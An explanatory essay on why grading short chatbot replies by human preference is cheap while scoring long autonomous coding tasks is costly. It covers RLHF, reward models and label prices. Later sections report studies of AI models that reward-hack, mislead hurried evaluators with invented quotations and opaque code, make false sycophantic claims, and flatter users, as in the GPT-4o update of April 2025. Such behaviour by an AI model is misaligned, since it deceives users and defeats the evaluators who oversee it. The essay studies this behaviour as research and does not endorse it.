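# Cheap human grading of short replies and costly reward signals for long autonomous tasks

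## Two kinds of work and two ways of scoring them

Language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, improve in large part by having their work scored. A person or another program scores what the model produces, and a training procedure then makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. Some scores cost far more than others. A person can judge a short answer within minutes. Scoring work that takes hours, such as repairing a fault in a large piece of software, requires a simulated workplace for the model to act in, a long and expensive attempt, and a reliable way to check whether the result is right. One view is that this difference in cost shaped the order in which abilities appeared, with skill at persuading people coming early and reliability on long tasks coming late.

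### How a score changes a model

Training has two phases, pretraining and post-training. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one) across an enormous body of text, most of it from the web. The resulting model mostly just continues text. Post-training is all the training that comes after. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) compares how two models responded to the prompt "The president of the united states in 2006 was". Meta's pretrained model, Llama 3.1 405B Base, gave George W. Bush's name and then continued with text about John McCain, an internet gambling law and the governor of Florida. Tülu 3 405B, which the Allen Institute for AI made by training Llama 3.1 further, answered in two sentences that Bush was president and that he served from 2001 to 2009.

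Some post-training is imitation, in which the model learns to predict, token by token, good answers written by people or stronger models. The rest repeats a cycle based on a reward signal, a score for how good an attempt was. The model usually makes several attempts at the same prompt, with enough randomness that they differ, and a grader gives each one a number. An algorithm then changes the model's parameters, the billions of internal numbers that determine its behaviour, so that the tokens in the better attempts become more probable and those in the worse attempts less so. This works without anyone supplying the right answer, as long as the grader can tell a better attempt from a worse one. Lambert considers that far easier than writing a good answer, for people and AI models alike.

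A rollout is one complete attempt. SemiAnalysis, an AI industry research firm, defines the unit that a training program uses as a rollout plus the reward assigned to it, which is a graded attempt.

For open-ended questions, the score is based on human preferences. In a preference comparison, a rater picks the better of two replies to the same prompt. Engineers use these choices to train a second model, called a reward model, to predict how people would grade new replies. They then train the language model to write replies that the reward model scores highly. This process is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). For mathematics and code, an automatic check can supply the score instead, for example by comparing the answer with a known one or running a unit test. Such a score is called a verifiable reward, and training on verifiable rewards has grown quickly since late 2024.

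### A short argument and a long repair

Suppose a user asks a model for 300 words in favour of a congestion charge. That length is realistic. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), AI systems arguing for positions on UK policy averaged 294 words per reply, against 54 for elite human debaters. Almost any adult who reads the language can compare two such replies and pick the better one in two or three minutes. The comparison requires a prompt, two replies, a screen that shows them side by side and some instructions about what "better" covers. Nobody needs to settle beforehand whether a congestion charge is a good idea, or whether the figures in the reply are true, because the rater is asked to judge only what is on the screen.

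The repair is a long autonomous task, which means it has many dependent steps that the model carries out with tools and without a person guiding each one. A program crashes on certain inputs, and the model has to find the fault and fix it. It does this through tool calls, in which the model writes a structured request, such as to open a file or run a test. An outside program executes the request and adds the result to the text the model reads, and the model continues from there. A hard repair may take hundreds of these calls, and each changes the conditions for the next. For example, an edit at call 40 alters what the test prints at call 41. In standard RLHF, by contrast, Lambert describes a fixed prompt and an episode that ends after a single action, the whole reply.

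Scoring the repair requires much more setup. Barber and Denain interviewed 18 people at AI laboratories and start-ups for the newsletter of the research organisation Epoch AI. They describe the parts of a typical bug-fixing task: a code repository at a specific commit (a saved version of the code), with a suite of tests that fail because of the bug; an operating system with the tools for working on the code; and a program that runs the tests afterwards to see whether they pass. The setting in which the model acts is called the environment, and the program that produces the score is called the grader.

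Once the grader exists, scoring is easy because tests run unattended, often in seconds or minutes, and can be repeated as often as needed. Without tests, an experienced programmer would have to read the change to judge whether it is correct, and far fewer people can do that than can read 300 words about traffic. The human effort goes instead into preparing the task and its tests, which can go wrong. One researcher told Barber and Denain that many different solutions may pass the same tests while some are clearly better engineering. Another warned that a careless setup lets the model look up later commits that contain the fix. Scoring well by exploiting a flaw in the grader is called reward hacking, and the people who build these tasks revise them many times to prevent it.

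The repair also takes longer to score. A model writes 300 words in seconds, but the repair has to finish before the tests mean much. The result is often a single pass or fail for several hundred actions, which is called a sparse reward.

### The price of a graded attempt

A short identity puts both jobs on one scale:

price of one graded attempt = T/n + G + J

Making the task costs T, which includes the grader and a share of the environment. The model makes n attempts at the task. Each attempt costs G to generate, mostly for computing, and J to judge.

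For the policy argument, T is close to zero, since somebody only has to type a question. G is also tiny. *Cheap RL tasks will waste compute* (Erdil, Barnett and Besiroglu, 2025) uses $15 per million tokens, the public price of xAI's Grok 4 at the time. At that rate, a 300-word reply, or about 400 tokens, costs about 0.6 cents. J therefore makes up nearly the whole price. Lambert puts one piece of human preference data in 2026 at about $1 or more, occasionally above $10, and the same judgement from an AI model at less than a cent. A reward model also lowers J, because the laboratory pays its raters once and spreads that expense over every reply the reward model scores.

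For the repair, the relative sizes of the terms are reversed. Most of the prices that interviewees gave Barber and Denain were between $200 and $2,000 per task. Erdil and colleagues assume 64 attempts per training run and five uses of each task, so n is 320. They also assume 500,000 tokens per attempt, which makes G $7.50. That token count was a projection made in August 2025 for the year ahead. Their company, Mechanize, builds such tasks and gains when laboratories pay more for them. With those inputs, T/n is between about $0.60 and $6.25, running the tests adds little, and a graded attempt costs roughly $8 to $14. If the laboratory uses the task in only one training run, n drops to 64 and a graded attempt costs about $11 to $39.

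These are rough numbers from different sources. On the lower range, a graded attempt at the repair costs around ten times as much as a $1 human comparison and about the same as a $10 one. That gap is smaller than the contrast between minutes of reading and hours of work would suggest, but it is far larger if an AI judge or a reward model scores the short reply. The average doesn't show that the laboratory has to spend all of T before it sees a single score, and that it may get very little for the money if the task turns out to be broken.

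The identity also doesn't measure how much a model learns from an attempt. Many algorithms learn by comparing attempts at the same task. As Barber and Denain explain, if every attempt passes or every attempt fails, the scores don't show which approach worked better. If a repair's pass rate, the share of attempts that succeed, is zero, 64 attempts at $7.50 each cost $480 in computing, and the model learns nothing from the task even though every attempt was graded correctly. If two of the 64 succeed, the cost is the same, but the algorithm has successful attempts to reinforce.

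Preference comparisons seldom fail in this way, because the grader usually prefers one of the two replies. Lambert points out that a model can learn from a well-labelled comparison even when both replies are wrong. In that case, it learns which wrong reply a person preferred. Whether that is worth a dollar depends on what the laboratory wants from the model, so a comparison's price and usefulness need to be assessed separately.

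### The claim in three parts

*Risks from AI persuasion* (Barnes, 2021) gives an early version of the argument. It argues that persuasion suits machine learning because it "can be done with a short horizon" and because feedback on it is easy to collect in bulk. With $100 million, a developer could pay people $20 an hour to chat with an AI for ten minutes at a time and then report their opinions, which would yield 30 million graded conversations. Acting in the world over days or years seemed to Barnes much harder to learn, so persuasive systems might arrive several years before systems capable of long-range strategic planning.

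Barnes was not confident that this would happen. In the essay, Barnes gives a 15% chance that highly competent persuasion would become technically possible at least a year or so before long-range planning. Barnes gives 30% each for two more modest kinds, an AI companion and an AI assistant that strongly influence their users' opinions, and describes the numbers as "very made-up".

The argument is easier to test when it is split into three propositions:

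- Short replies were cheap to grade.
- Long autonomous tasks were costly to grade.
- This difference in cost made persuasive skill arrive before dependable long work.

The claims about cost can be checked, at least in principle, against raters' wages, the prices of environments and computing bills. The date also matters, because a judgement that needed a paid person in 2022 may need only another model now.

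The causal proposition could be false even if both statements about cost are true, because it also requires that persuasive skill came first and that cheap grading produced the lead. Deciding which skill came first requires a standard for each, since a model that wins arguments with volunteers has shown some persuasive skill, while one that completes a long repair half the time is not yet dependable. The lead could also have other causes. Pretraining text contains many arguments between people, so a model may argue well before any rater has seen its work, and Barnes listed the availability of proficient humans to imitate among the reasons to expect early persuasion. Long tasks may also be hard for reasons that free and perfect grading would not remove, such as small errors that accumulate over several hundred steps.

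### Approval and belief change

The argument has a further gap, because the cheap grades measured human approval, a rater's view that a reply is good or correct, whether or not it is. Stanford CRFM's *HELM Instruct* (2024), a framework for evaluating how well models follow instructions, describes human pairwise evaluation as a person receiving two outputs and selecting the "better" one. The 20,000 human judgements that accompany *AlpacaEval*, a tool for ranking chat models, likewise record which of two outputs somebody preferred.

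El-Sayed and Brown (2024) cite a definition of AI persuasion as "a process by which AI systems alter the beliefs of their users", so measuring it requires assessing the same person's beliefs at least twice. In the experiments of Hackenburg and colleagues, participants rated their agreement with a policy position from 0 to 100, held a text conversation with a median length of 14 minutes, and then rated the same position again. A move from 40 to 52 is a belief change of 12 points. The researchers compared these participants with others who chatted about a neutral topic, so that changes unrelated to the arguments would not count as persuasion.

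A reply can score well on either measure and poorly on the other. A rater who already supports the congestion charge may find the 300-word case for it excellent but end up no more convinced than before. An opponent may judge the rival reply better written and still become five points less hostile to the charge. Many of the prompts that raters see, such as requests for a recipe, a summary or a few lines of code, contain no disputed claim that anyone could change their mind about.

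Barnes estimated the cost of conversations that end with the listener reporting their opinion, which is close to a measure of belief change. Most raters instead reported whether they approved of a reply. For cheap grading of this kind to explain why models are persuasive, the qualities that win a comparison must also change opinions. That is plausible, since clarity, confidence and a good supply of facts might do both, but it needs to be tested empirically.

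Belief change also has weaknesses as a score. Barnes noted that what people profess straight after a conversation may not last, and may not be what they really believe. The score also doesn't show how the change came about, so a 12-point shift counts the same whether sound evidence or a misleading selection of facts produced it. *Lies, Damned Lies, and Distributional Language Statistics* (2024) observes that there may be no clear line between rational and manipulative persuasion, for instance when a speaker selects true facts to support a case.

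## Collecting human comparisons of short replies

A laboratory collects comparisons of short replies in a cycle repeated for weeks or months. Its staff write guidelines, gather prompts, have the current model answer each prompt twice, and show both answers to a rater. They check the rater's choices, train a reward model on them, use that reward model to improve the language model, and start again with the improved model's replies. Each choice takes a few minutes at most but requires a lot of preparation.

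### From the guidelines to the choice

Raters first need guidelines that explain what "better" covers. Lambert describes these as intricate documents, full of corner cases and priorities, that the laboratory and its data supplier settle before work begins. *RLAIF vs. RLHF* (Lee, Phatale and colleagues, 2024) includes an example for summaries of Reddit posts, written for an AI labeller in the style of instructions for people. It covers coherence, accuracy, coverage of the main points and overall quality. Some guidelines also explain how to check a reply. For the family of reward models in *Skywork-Reward-V2* (Liu, Zeng and colleagues, 2025), from the company Skywork AI, raters had to check factual claims with a search engine and have a language model run any code. They could consult AI systems but had to make the final judgement themselves.

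Raters can write the prompts themselves. When Meta collected comparisons for its Llama 2 chat models, released in 2023, each rater wrote a prompt and then chose between two replies to it. This gave Meta a wide variety of prompts, but people who judge replies to their own prompts may favour the reply that agrees with them, a concern Lambert traces to the AI researcher John Schulman. Having different people write the prompts and judge the replies avoids this problem but makes long conversations impractical, because someone has to keep the conversation going in real time.

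The replies should come from the model in training or a close relative. Engineers call such data "on-policy". Models write differently, so comparisons of one model's replies are a less reliable guide to another's. Meta took the two replies from different variants of its model and varied the randomness of the sampling, which made the replies less alike.

The rater then sees both replies on one screen. In an interface Anthropic used for its early work on Claude, the rater talked with the model and marked a preference on an eight-point scale, from strongly favouring one reply to strongly favouring the other. The even number of points ruled out a tie. Before training the reward model, the researchers reduced the eight points to two, so the model learned only which reply had won. When raters judge every turn of a conversation, it normally continues from the reply they chose, so one conversation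 yields several comparisons.

Raters disagree often enough that their labels need checking. One method is to give the same pair to several people. In *HRLAIF* (2024), a paper on replacing human labels with AI ones, three annotators labelled each pair. When Lee and colleagues had three people rank the same replies, agreement was between 0.6 and 0.7, where 1 is perfect. Liu and colleagues had people without AI tools label pairs that the team had already carefully verified. The new labels matched the verified ones for 81% of objective questions and 76% of subjective ones. If a rater couldn't decide between two replies, the team discarded the pair.

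A supplier typically delivers the comparisons in weekly batches. In Lambert's example of a small contract, deliveries run for six weeks. The laboratory uses the early batches to correct the guidelines and expects to discard a larger share of them than of later ones. It hopes to see the model improve by the fourth or fifth week. Each round of retraining changes how the model writes, so the next round needs fresh replies. Lambert counts 14 stages in the data collection for Llama 2. The schedule is hard on inexperienced teams because the comparisons keep arriving even if their training software isn't ready, and may concern replies from a model that the team already considers poor.

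### Rankings, ratings and free votes

A laboratory could instead ask for a rating, such as a score from 1 to 5 for a single reply. Lambert reports that common practice is to train on rankings and keep any ratings as supporting information. One reason is that ratings need a shared standard. If one rater's 4 is another's 3, the scores reflect differences between raters as well as between replies. A comparison only requires each rater to be consistent across two texts. Liu and colleagues noted that separate scores had worked better in some other research, but rejected them because they couldn't hold human and AI labellers to one standard.

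Rankings also work less well when the replies are equally good. Lee and colleagues found that many replies to sensitive prompts were equally safe, so they had people mark each one as harmless or harmful instead of ranking them. *Peering Through Preferences* (2023) reports that researchers had used both formats for years without systematically comparing their effects.

The choice of rater depends on the prompt. Almost anyone can compare two arguments for a congestion charge, but Liu and colleagues found that for some prompts only a specialist could tell which reply was better. Specialists are also harder to book, and Lambert says that buyers of comparisons in mathematics and coding must reserve raters weeks ahead. According to Lambert, professional workforces now produce the datasets for the most popular language models. These workforces can be small, and Liu and colleagues used fewer than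 20 trained annotators.

Users grade replies for free. ChatGPT has sometimes shown users two replies and asked which is better. Arena (formerly Chatbot Arena) is a public website where visitors vote between two models' answers or declare a tie. Many chat products also put thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons under each reply. In the earlier cost identity, the task and the judgement are then almost free, because the user supplies the prompt and reads the replies.

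These votes are harder to use than paid comparisons because users follow no guidelines and don't have to check facts. Lambert shows a pair of ChatGPT replies so similar in content that a vote between them would carry little information. When users give a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, they rate one reply without comparing it to another, although some algorithms, such as Kahneman-Tversky Optimization, can train on these labels directly. Some companies train later models on the votes, and others use them only to find out which of two models people prefer.

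### Turning choices into a reward model

A pile of choices covers only the replies that raters saw. To score new ones, engineers fit a reward model, most often with a formula that the statisticians Bradley and Terry published in 1952. It assumes that each reply has a hidden strength and that people's choices reflect those strengths with some noise. For a prompt x and two replies a and b, the probability that a rater prefers a is

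P(a preferred to b) = σ(r(x,a) − r(x,b)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Here r(x,a) is the reward model's score for reply a, and σ turns the difference between two scores into a probability. Equal scores give 50%, and a large lead gives a probability close to 100%. Adding 10 points to both scores doesn't change the probability, because it depends only on their difference.

The reward model itself is usually a language model with a small extra layer that outputs a single number in place of the next token. Training adjusts it to make the raters' actual choices as probable as possible, which means minimising this loss for each comparison:

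loss = −log σ(r(x, chosen reply) − r(x, rejected reply))

Suppose the reward model scores one argument for the congestion charge at 1.2 and another at 0.4. The predicted chance that a rater prefers the higher-scoring argument is σ(0.8), or about 69%. If the rater prefers it, the loss is −log 0.69, or 0.37 with natural logarithms, and training widens the gap slightly. If the rater prefers the other argument, the loss is −log 0.31, or 1.17, and training narrows the gap with a push more than twice as strong. Over many thousands of comparisons, these pushes produce scores that agree with most of the raters' choices.

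Reward models don't agree with every human choice. When Lee and colleagues tested reward models on human choices kept out of training, the models picked the reply the person had preferred in 79% of cases for summaries, 76% for helpful conversation and 72% for harmless conversation. Some of the disagreement arises because the models give each reply a single score. People may prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, and no set of single scores can reproduce that cycle. Liu and colleagues say such cycles tend to arise when replies are nearly tied, when a question has several defensible answers, or when groups of raters want different things.

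### Many scores from one choice

Raters have to see two replies, but a trained reward model can score a single reply, and each additional score can take little computing. Liu and colleagues' reward models have between 0.6 and 8 billion parameters, while the largest Llama 3.1 model has 405 billion.

In the experiment on Reddit summaries, Lee and colleagues had about 92,000 human comparisons, which OpenAI had collected earlier, and trained their model in eight passes over roughly 117,000 posts. If the model wrote one summary per post in each pass, the reward model scored about 930,000 summaries, or ten for every human comparison. At their estimate of $0.67 per label, the comparisons would have cost about $62,000, or less than 7 cents per scored summary. A second training run with the same reward model would halve the cost per summary.

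A laboratory can't rely on the same comparisons indefinitely. As training changes the language model, its replies become less like the ones that raters judged, and the reward model's scores become less trustworthy. Engineers slow this drift by subtracting a penalty from the reward when the model moves far from its starting point. The drift is also the main reason they repeat the cycle of collecting new comparisons and training a new reward model.

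### Learning from two bad replies

When an early model writes two poor arguments for the congestion charge, a rater can still say which is worse, even if one contains an invented statistic and the other digresses into the history of the London Underground.

The Bradley-Terry loss can use such a choice because it depends only on the difference between the two replies' scores, so neither reply has to be good. Whichever reply the rater picks, the loss is above zero, and training raises that reply's score relative to the other's. Comparisons therefore work from the start of training, when a model may produce almost no acceptable replies, and they still work when nearly all its replies are acceptable.

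A comparison is more informative when the replies differ more. When Meta collected comparisons for Llama 2, raters also recorded how strongly they preferred the reply they chose. Meta's reward model for helpfulness matched 81% of their choices between clearly different replies. For pairs that raters found almost equal, it matched only 55%, and guessing would match about 50%. Liu and colleagues found many such pairs in public datasets. In some, the user had asked a vague question and both replies requested clarification in slightly different words. Forcing raters to choose between such replies produces labels that are mostly noise.

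### What a comparison costs

Published prices vary with the year, the difficulty of the prompts and the number of people who judge each pair.

| Source and date | Human label | AI label |
|---|---|---|
| Lee and colleagues, 2023 list prices | $0.67 | $0.06 |
| *HRLAIF*, 2024 | ¥6.3 per pair, with three annotators | ¥0.32 to ¥0.35 for all nine replies to a prompt |
| Liu and colleagues, 2025 | $0.10 to $0.70 | $0.05, assumed in a sample budget |
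| Lambert, 2026 | about $1 or more, sometimes above $10 | less than $0.01 |

Lee and colleagues based their estimates on price lists. Google Cloud charged about 11 cents per 50 words for human classification, and a post with its two summaries averaged 304 words. Their estimate for human labelling excludes training raters and any premium for experts. The AI price covers running GPT-4 twice per pair, with the order of the summaries reversed the second time, because AI labellers often favour a particular position. When Lee and colleagues swapped the replies, the largest of the Google models they tested chose the same position 18% of the time and the smallest 56%.

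In the project described by Liu and colleagues, each pair took between 10 seconds and 5 minutes to label. The team completed 2,000 to 3,000 pairs a week for about nine months, which comes to roughly 80,000 to 120,000. The price per pair was low because the team labelled existing pairs from public datasets and gave priority to objective questions, many of which an AI system had checked in advance, and because some of the raters were co-authors who worked without pay.

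The price of AI labels has fallen much faster than the price of human ones. A human label cost about 11 times as much as an AI label in 2023, and on Lambert's figures for 2026 the ratio is at least 100. It is less clear whether the two are equally useful. In experiments by Lee and colleagues, people judging summaries had no overall preference between a model trained on AI labels and one trained on human labels, and they chose each over the starting model a little more than 70% of the time. However, *HRLAIF* reports that basic AI labelling was markedly less accurate on problem-solving prompts than on open questions, and Liu and colleagues got unsatisfactory results from automatic labelling without human guidance. Lambert's rule of thumb is that human labels are noisy but have little systematic bias, while AI labels are consistent but can be wrong in the same direction every time. For that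 reason, developers still use human data in training despite its higher price.

### Cheap units and large bills

A set of 100,000 human comparisons costs $50,000 at $0.50 each, $100,000 at $1 and $1 million at $10. AI labels for the same set would cost less than $1,000 at Lambert's price. Meta collected over 1.4 million human comparisons for Llama 2. At $1 each, they would cost over $1.4 million.

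These totals are a reason to doubt that human grading is cheap. Lambert describes a contract of about $500,000 as a small one and thinks laboratories have probably spent millions of dollars on comparisons that never contributed to a final model. The buyer also has to find a supplier with spare capacity, negotiate terms and keep a model running for the raters to judge. Some suppliers have delivered what they promised only after a customer threatened legal or financial action. Many newcomers use AI feedback or somebody else's reward model instead, more because of the expense and work of getting started than because of the price of each label.

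The objection is right about the total, but the low price per comparison explains why that total bought so much. At $1 each, $500,000 pays for 500,000 comparisons, each of which can use a different prompt. At the $200 to $2,000 per task that Barber and Denain's interviewees quoted, the same money buys between 250 and 2,500 bug-fixing tasks, before computing costs. A laboratory can run hundreds of attempts at each task, so the number of grades doesn't shrink in proportion, but the grades cover far fewer situations. The low price per comparison also makes mistakes cheaper to find. A team can buy 2,000 comparisons for about $2,000, discover that raters have misread the guidelines, and correct the misunderstanding before the next batch.

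Adding more pairs helps little if their quality is poor, though. Liu and colleagues added 12 million unchecked pairs to their starting set and saw almost no improvement in the reward model. When they used 290,000 pairs from a mixture that people and AI labellers had sorted together, an 8-billion-parameter reward model outperformed the best earlier open one, which had 70 billion parameters.

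## What models learn from quick human approval

Carefully sorting comparisons removes bad labels, but it can't add knowledge the raters lacked when they chose. A rater with three minutes judges a reply partly by how it looks, and a reward model trained on those judgements learns to score appearance too. The model being trained against it can then raise its score by becoming more convincing, even if it becomes no more accurate.

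### Three scores for one reply

Suppose a model reads a long story, chooses between two answers to a question about it, and writes a paragraph defending its choice. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, distinguish three scores for such a reply:

- True correctness is whether the model chose the right answer. Establishing it usually takes experts working without a time limit, often several per question.
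- The hurried verdict is what one person decides after a few minutes.
- The reward-model score is a program's imitation of hurried verdicts.

Laboratories mostly train on the reward-model score and hope that correctness will rise along with it.

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, work out when that hope is justified. They analyse an idealised version of RLHF in which training maximises the reward-model score minus a penalty for moving away from the starting model. The best solution reweights the replies that the starting model would have given:

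new probability of reply y = old probability of y × e^(β·r(y)) / Z

Here r(y) is the reward-model score, β is the strength of the training, and Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. When β is small, the average of any property g of the replies changes by approximately

change in average g ≈ β × Cov(g, r)

The covariance is positive if the starting model's replies to a prompt tend to score higher when they have more of the property, such as correctness or a rater's approval. Training on scores that favor approved replies therefore raises approval, but it raises correctness only if correct replies also tend to score higher.

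Training can raise human approval without making a model's answers more accurate. Suppose half of a model's answers are correct, half are well argued, and the two qualities are unrelated. The reward model scores well-argued replies 1 and badly argued ones 0. With β = 1, training raises the share of well-argued replies from 50% to 73%, while the share of correct ones stays at 50%. If hurried raters approve 70% of well-argued replies and 40% of the others, approval rises from 55% to 62%. Raters also approve more of the wrong replies, because those are now better argued. If the reward model added another point for a correct answer, the share of correct replies would also rise to 73%.

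### The experiment of September 2024

Wen and colleagues tested for this effect with human evaluators and two 7-billion-parameter models, which were small even in 2024. Llama 2 7B answered questions from QuALITY, a reading-comprehension dataset with passages of about 5,000 tokens, and argued for its answers. DeepSeek-Coder 7B wrote Python programs for APPS, a collection of algorithmic problems with an average of 34 unit tests each. The researchers could measure correctness automatically because QuALITY has an answer key, produced by three to five people per question without time limits, and APPS has its tests.

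The researchers trained the question-answering model in two runs. One used a task-specific reward model, fitted to about 8,500 human evaluations of answers and arguments. The other used a general reward model, fitted to about 38,700 preference votes from Arena. They had too few human evaluations of programs to fit a reward model, so they simulated one. Evaluators in a pilot study had checked each program with an average of 2.4 simple tests, so the simulated reward was 1 if a program passed its two simplest tests in APPS and 0 otherwise. This reward had a correlation of 0.59 with human verdicts, close to the 0.63 correlation between two human evaluators. Actual correctness correlated with human verdicts at only 0.49.

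Wen and colleagues hired 45 experienced readers through the freelance site Upwork, and 20 students who knew Python. They dropped those who did badly, worked carelessly or cheated in a trial round, which left 35 readers and 10 programmers. Readers could see the passage and had 3 minutes per question. Programmers could run their own tests and had 10 minutes per program. Neither group knew whether an output came from the model before or after RLHF. Readers earned $3 for a correct judgement and $1.50 otherwise. Programmers earned between $1 and $9, with the maximum for a correct judgement made with full confidence.

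| Training run | Rise in approval | Evaluators' error rate | Wrong outputs approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, task-specific reward model | 6.0 points | 42.9% to 58.5% | 41.0% to 65.1% |
| Questions, general reward model | 9.4 points | 40.8% to 48.2% | 46.7% to 70.2% |
| Programs, simulated reward | 14.3 points | 31.3% to 45.7% | 29.6% to 47.9% |

Correctness barely changed in any of the three runs. The last column gives the false positive rate, which rose by up to 24.1 points for questions and by 18.3 points for programs. Wen and colleagues calculated it only from items that the model got wrong both before and after training, so harder questions can't explain the rise. After training with the task-specific reward model, evaluators were wrong more than half the time.

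Graders made more errors after RLHF even though they tried as hard as before. Readers used their full three minutes in both conditions, and programmers spent slightly longer on the programs written after RLHF (558 seconds against 540) and wrote slightly more tests. The error rate rose for 71% and 76% of readers in the two question-answering runs, and for 90% of programmers, so the increase wasn't due to a few gullible people.

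### How the wrong answers became convincing

Before RLHF, the question-answering model often began by defending answer A and finished by defending B, or cited evidence unrelated to its choice. After RLHF, its arguments were more consistent and their fallacies were harder to spot. In one case, it defended a wrong answer about open-access journals with invented quotations full of economic statistics. The evaluator accepted the answer and cited the statistics as a reason. In other cases, it quoted real sentences from the passage that seemed to support the wrong answer, so even evaluators who checked the quotations could be misled.

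Training changed the programs in a similar way. Incorrect programs often passed all three to five of an evaluator's tests, which the model had never seen. One passed all of the evaluator's tests but only 26.8% of the full APPS suite. The starting model's program for the same problem passed 58.3% of the suite but failed the evaluator's first test. After training, incorrect programs also had fewer helper functions and more tangled logic, which made them harder to check by reading. They had fewer of the obvious mistakes that evaluators looked for first, such as reading past the end of a list.

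As a control, Wen and colleagues trained the models on true correctness, rewarding only right answers and programs that passed every test. Correctness improved, human approval rose only slightly or fell, and the false positive rate rose much less than before. The question-answering model's explanations were generally unconvincing because the reward did not encourage good ones, and many evaluators chose "unsure". This suggests that the flawed reward caused most of the misleading behaviour, since the same training procedure did much less harm with a better reward.

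The experiment was limited by its small models, the time pressure on evaluators, and its use of a simulated programming reward. Evaluators could only judge outputs right or wrong, and more detailed feedback might have been more reliable. The experiment also didn't measure belief change as defined earlier, because nobody recorded what evaluators thought before they read the model's argument. Still, many ended up believing a false answer, so the result is closer to evidence of persuasion than an ordinary preference comparison would be.

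### A failed replication

A later reanalysis by Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, casts doubt on how well the experiment represents ordinary RLHF. They found that the original code cut each QuALITY story to 482 tokens before giving it to the model. Using GPT-4o as a judge, they estimated that in 86% to 88% of examples the shortened story didn't contain enough information to answer the question. Both reward models received the question, the answers and the argument, but none of the story.

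The model therefore usually couldn't work out the right answer, and the reward model couldn't recognise one. When Chandna and colleagues reran the original training, the model gave the same letter about 98% of the time. Almost the only way it could get a higher score was to make a plausible argument.

They then fixed the run that used the general reward model. They gave both models the full story, replaced Llama 2 with Llama 3.1, which can read much longer texts, and had the model reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training, whereas it had stayed near 50% in the original run. When they restored the truncation but kept the other changes, the model learned little beyond guessing. However, accuracy no longer fell as the reward rose, so truncation alone doesn't explain the original pattern, and the change of model or prompt must also have mattered.

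Wen and colleagues responded that they had limited the information by design, because real raters often can't read a long source either. This is true of many raters. At 250 words a minute, a 5,000-token passage takes about 15 minutes to read, five times as long as the evaluators had. But they didn't mention the truncation in their paper, and they presented the setup as standard practice, although a laboratory that wanted accurate answers would normally let its model read the story.

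The reanalysis leaves much open because Chandna and colleagues repaired only one of the three runs and didn't repeat the human study. The programming run had similar but milder problems, with about a third of the problem descriptions cut short. Chandna and colleagues also accept that optimising for human feedback creates an incentive to mislead people. Together, the two studies support a narrower conclusion than the original title suggests. Training improves the argument when neither the model nor the grader can tell which answer is right, but even a general reward model can improve the answer when both have the evidence.

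### Length, confidence and agreement

Raters and reward models also have biases that don't depend on missing text. Wen and colleagues cite earlier research in which people approved flawed replies that were long, assertive or flattering. Researchers have since measured each of these biases, though sometimes in reward models rather than in people.

*Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) compares reward models' choices with people's on 100 questions from Arena, using replies altered to be, for example, longer, vaguer or heavier with jargon. The mismatch exceeded 50% for vagueness and jargon, was lowest for structured formatting, at about 15%, and fell in between for length. The reward models therefore favored features such as length more than people did. AI judges also departed from human preferences, most of all on length and vagueness, so replacing raters with cheaper AI labels doesn't remove the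 problem.

The evidence on confidence comes from *Machine Bullshit* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025), in which a Llama 3 model with 8 billion parameters advised a simulated shop's customers, who could see only a product's price. When the model had no information about the feature a customer wanted, it claimed that the product had it in 20.9% of cases before RLHF and 84.5% after RLHF aimed at immediate user satisfaction. When it had been told that the feature was missing, false claims rose from 11.8% to 67.9%. Liang and colleagues also used the probabilities the model gave to multiple-choice answers to estimate what it treated as true, and concluded that training had changed its claims much more than its ability to tell what was true. The experiment measures the effect of rewarding satisfaction in one small model, and doesn't establish how strongly human raters prefer confident replies.

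The most detailed evidence is on sycophancy, a model's tendency to endorse what the user believes even when the belief is false. Shapira and colleagues added false beliefs to factual questions, for example by having the user suggest a wrong answer or challenge a right one. For each prompt, they generated 64 replies that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the mistake, then scored them with public reward models. On 30% to 40% of prompts, the agreeing replies had the higher average score.

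On the remaining prompts, the reward models generally scored correction higher than agreement, so more optimisation should make a model more truthful there. Shapira and colleagues tested this by having a model write several replies and keeping the highest-scoring one. As the number of replies grew, sycophancy rose on prompts where agreement scored higher and fell on the others. Across all prompts, a model was more sycophantic after RLHF than before.

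They trace this leaning towards agreement to comparisons between an agreeing reply and a correcting one. Whether the comparisons favour agreement or correction depends on the average strength of the raters' preferences, measured in log-odds, as well as on how often agreement wins. Suppose raters compare ten agreeing replies with the same correction. They choose nine of them over the correction 60% of the time, but choose the tenth, which contains a glaring falsehood, only 1% of the time. The nine mild preferences add up to 3.6 in log-odds and the strong rejection contributes −4.6, so a reward model that fits these choices gives the agreeing replies a lower average score than the correction. Errors that raters reliably catch can therefore outweigh many mild preferences for agreement, but subtle errors don't provide the same protection.

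### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On Thursday 24 April 2025, OpenAI began rolling out a GPT-4o update that leaned towards agreeing with people in ChatGPT, which the company said had 500 million weekly users. It finished the rollout the next day. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive actions. By Sunday the company had concluded that something was wrong, and late that night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives before each conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

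OpenAI's first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, said that the company had focused too much on short-term feedback and that the replies had become "overly supportive but disingenuous". In a longer account on 2 May, OpenAI said that the GPT‑4o update had added a reward signal based on ChatGPT's thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons. It said this signal was often useful, since a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong, but that users' feedback can favour agreeable replies. According to OpenAI, the new signal and other changes had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

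OpenAI's early assessment was that several changes in the update, which had each looked beneficial alone, may have combined to cause the problem. Besides using data from the thumbs buttons, the update changed how the model used memory and newer data. OpenAI published no experiment that removed only the thumbs data.

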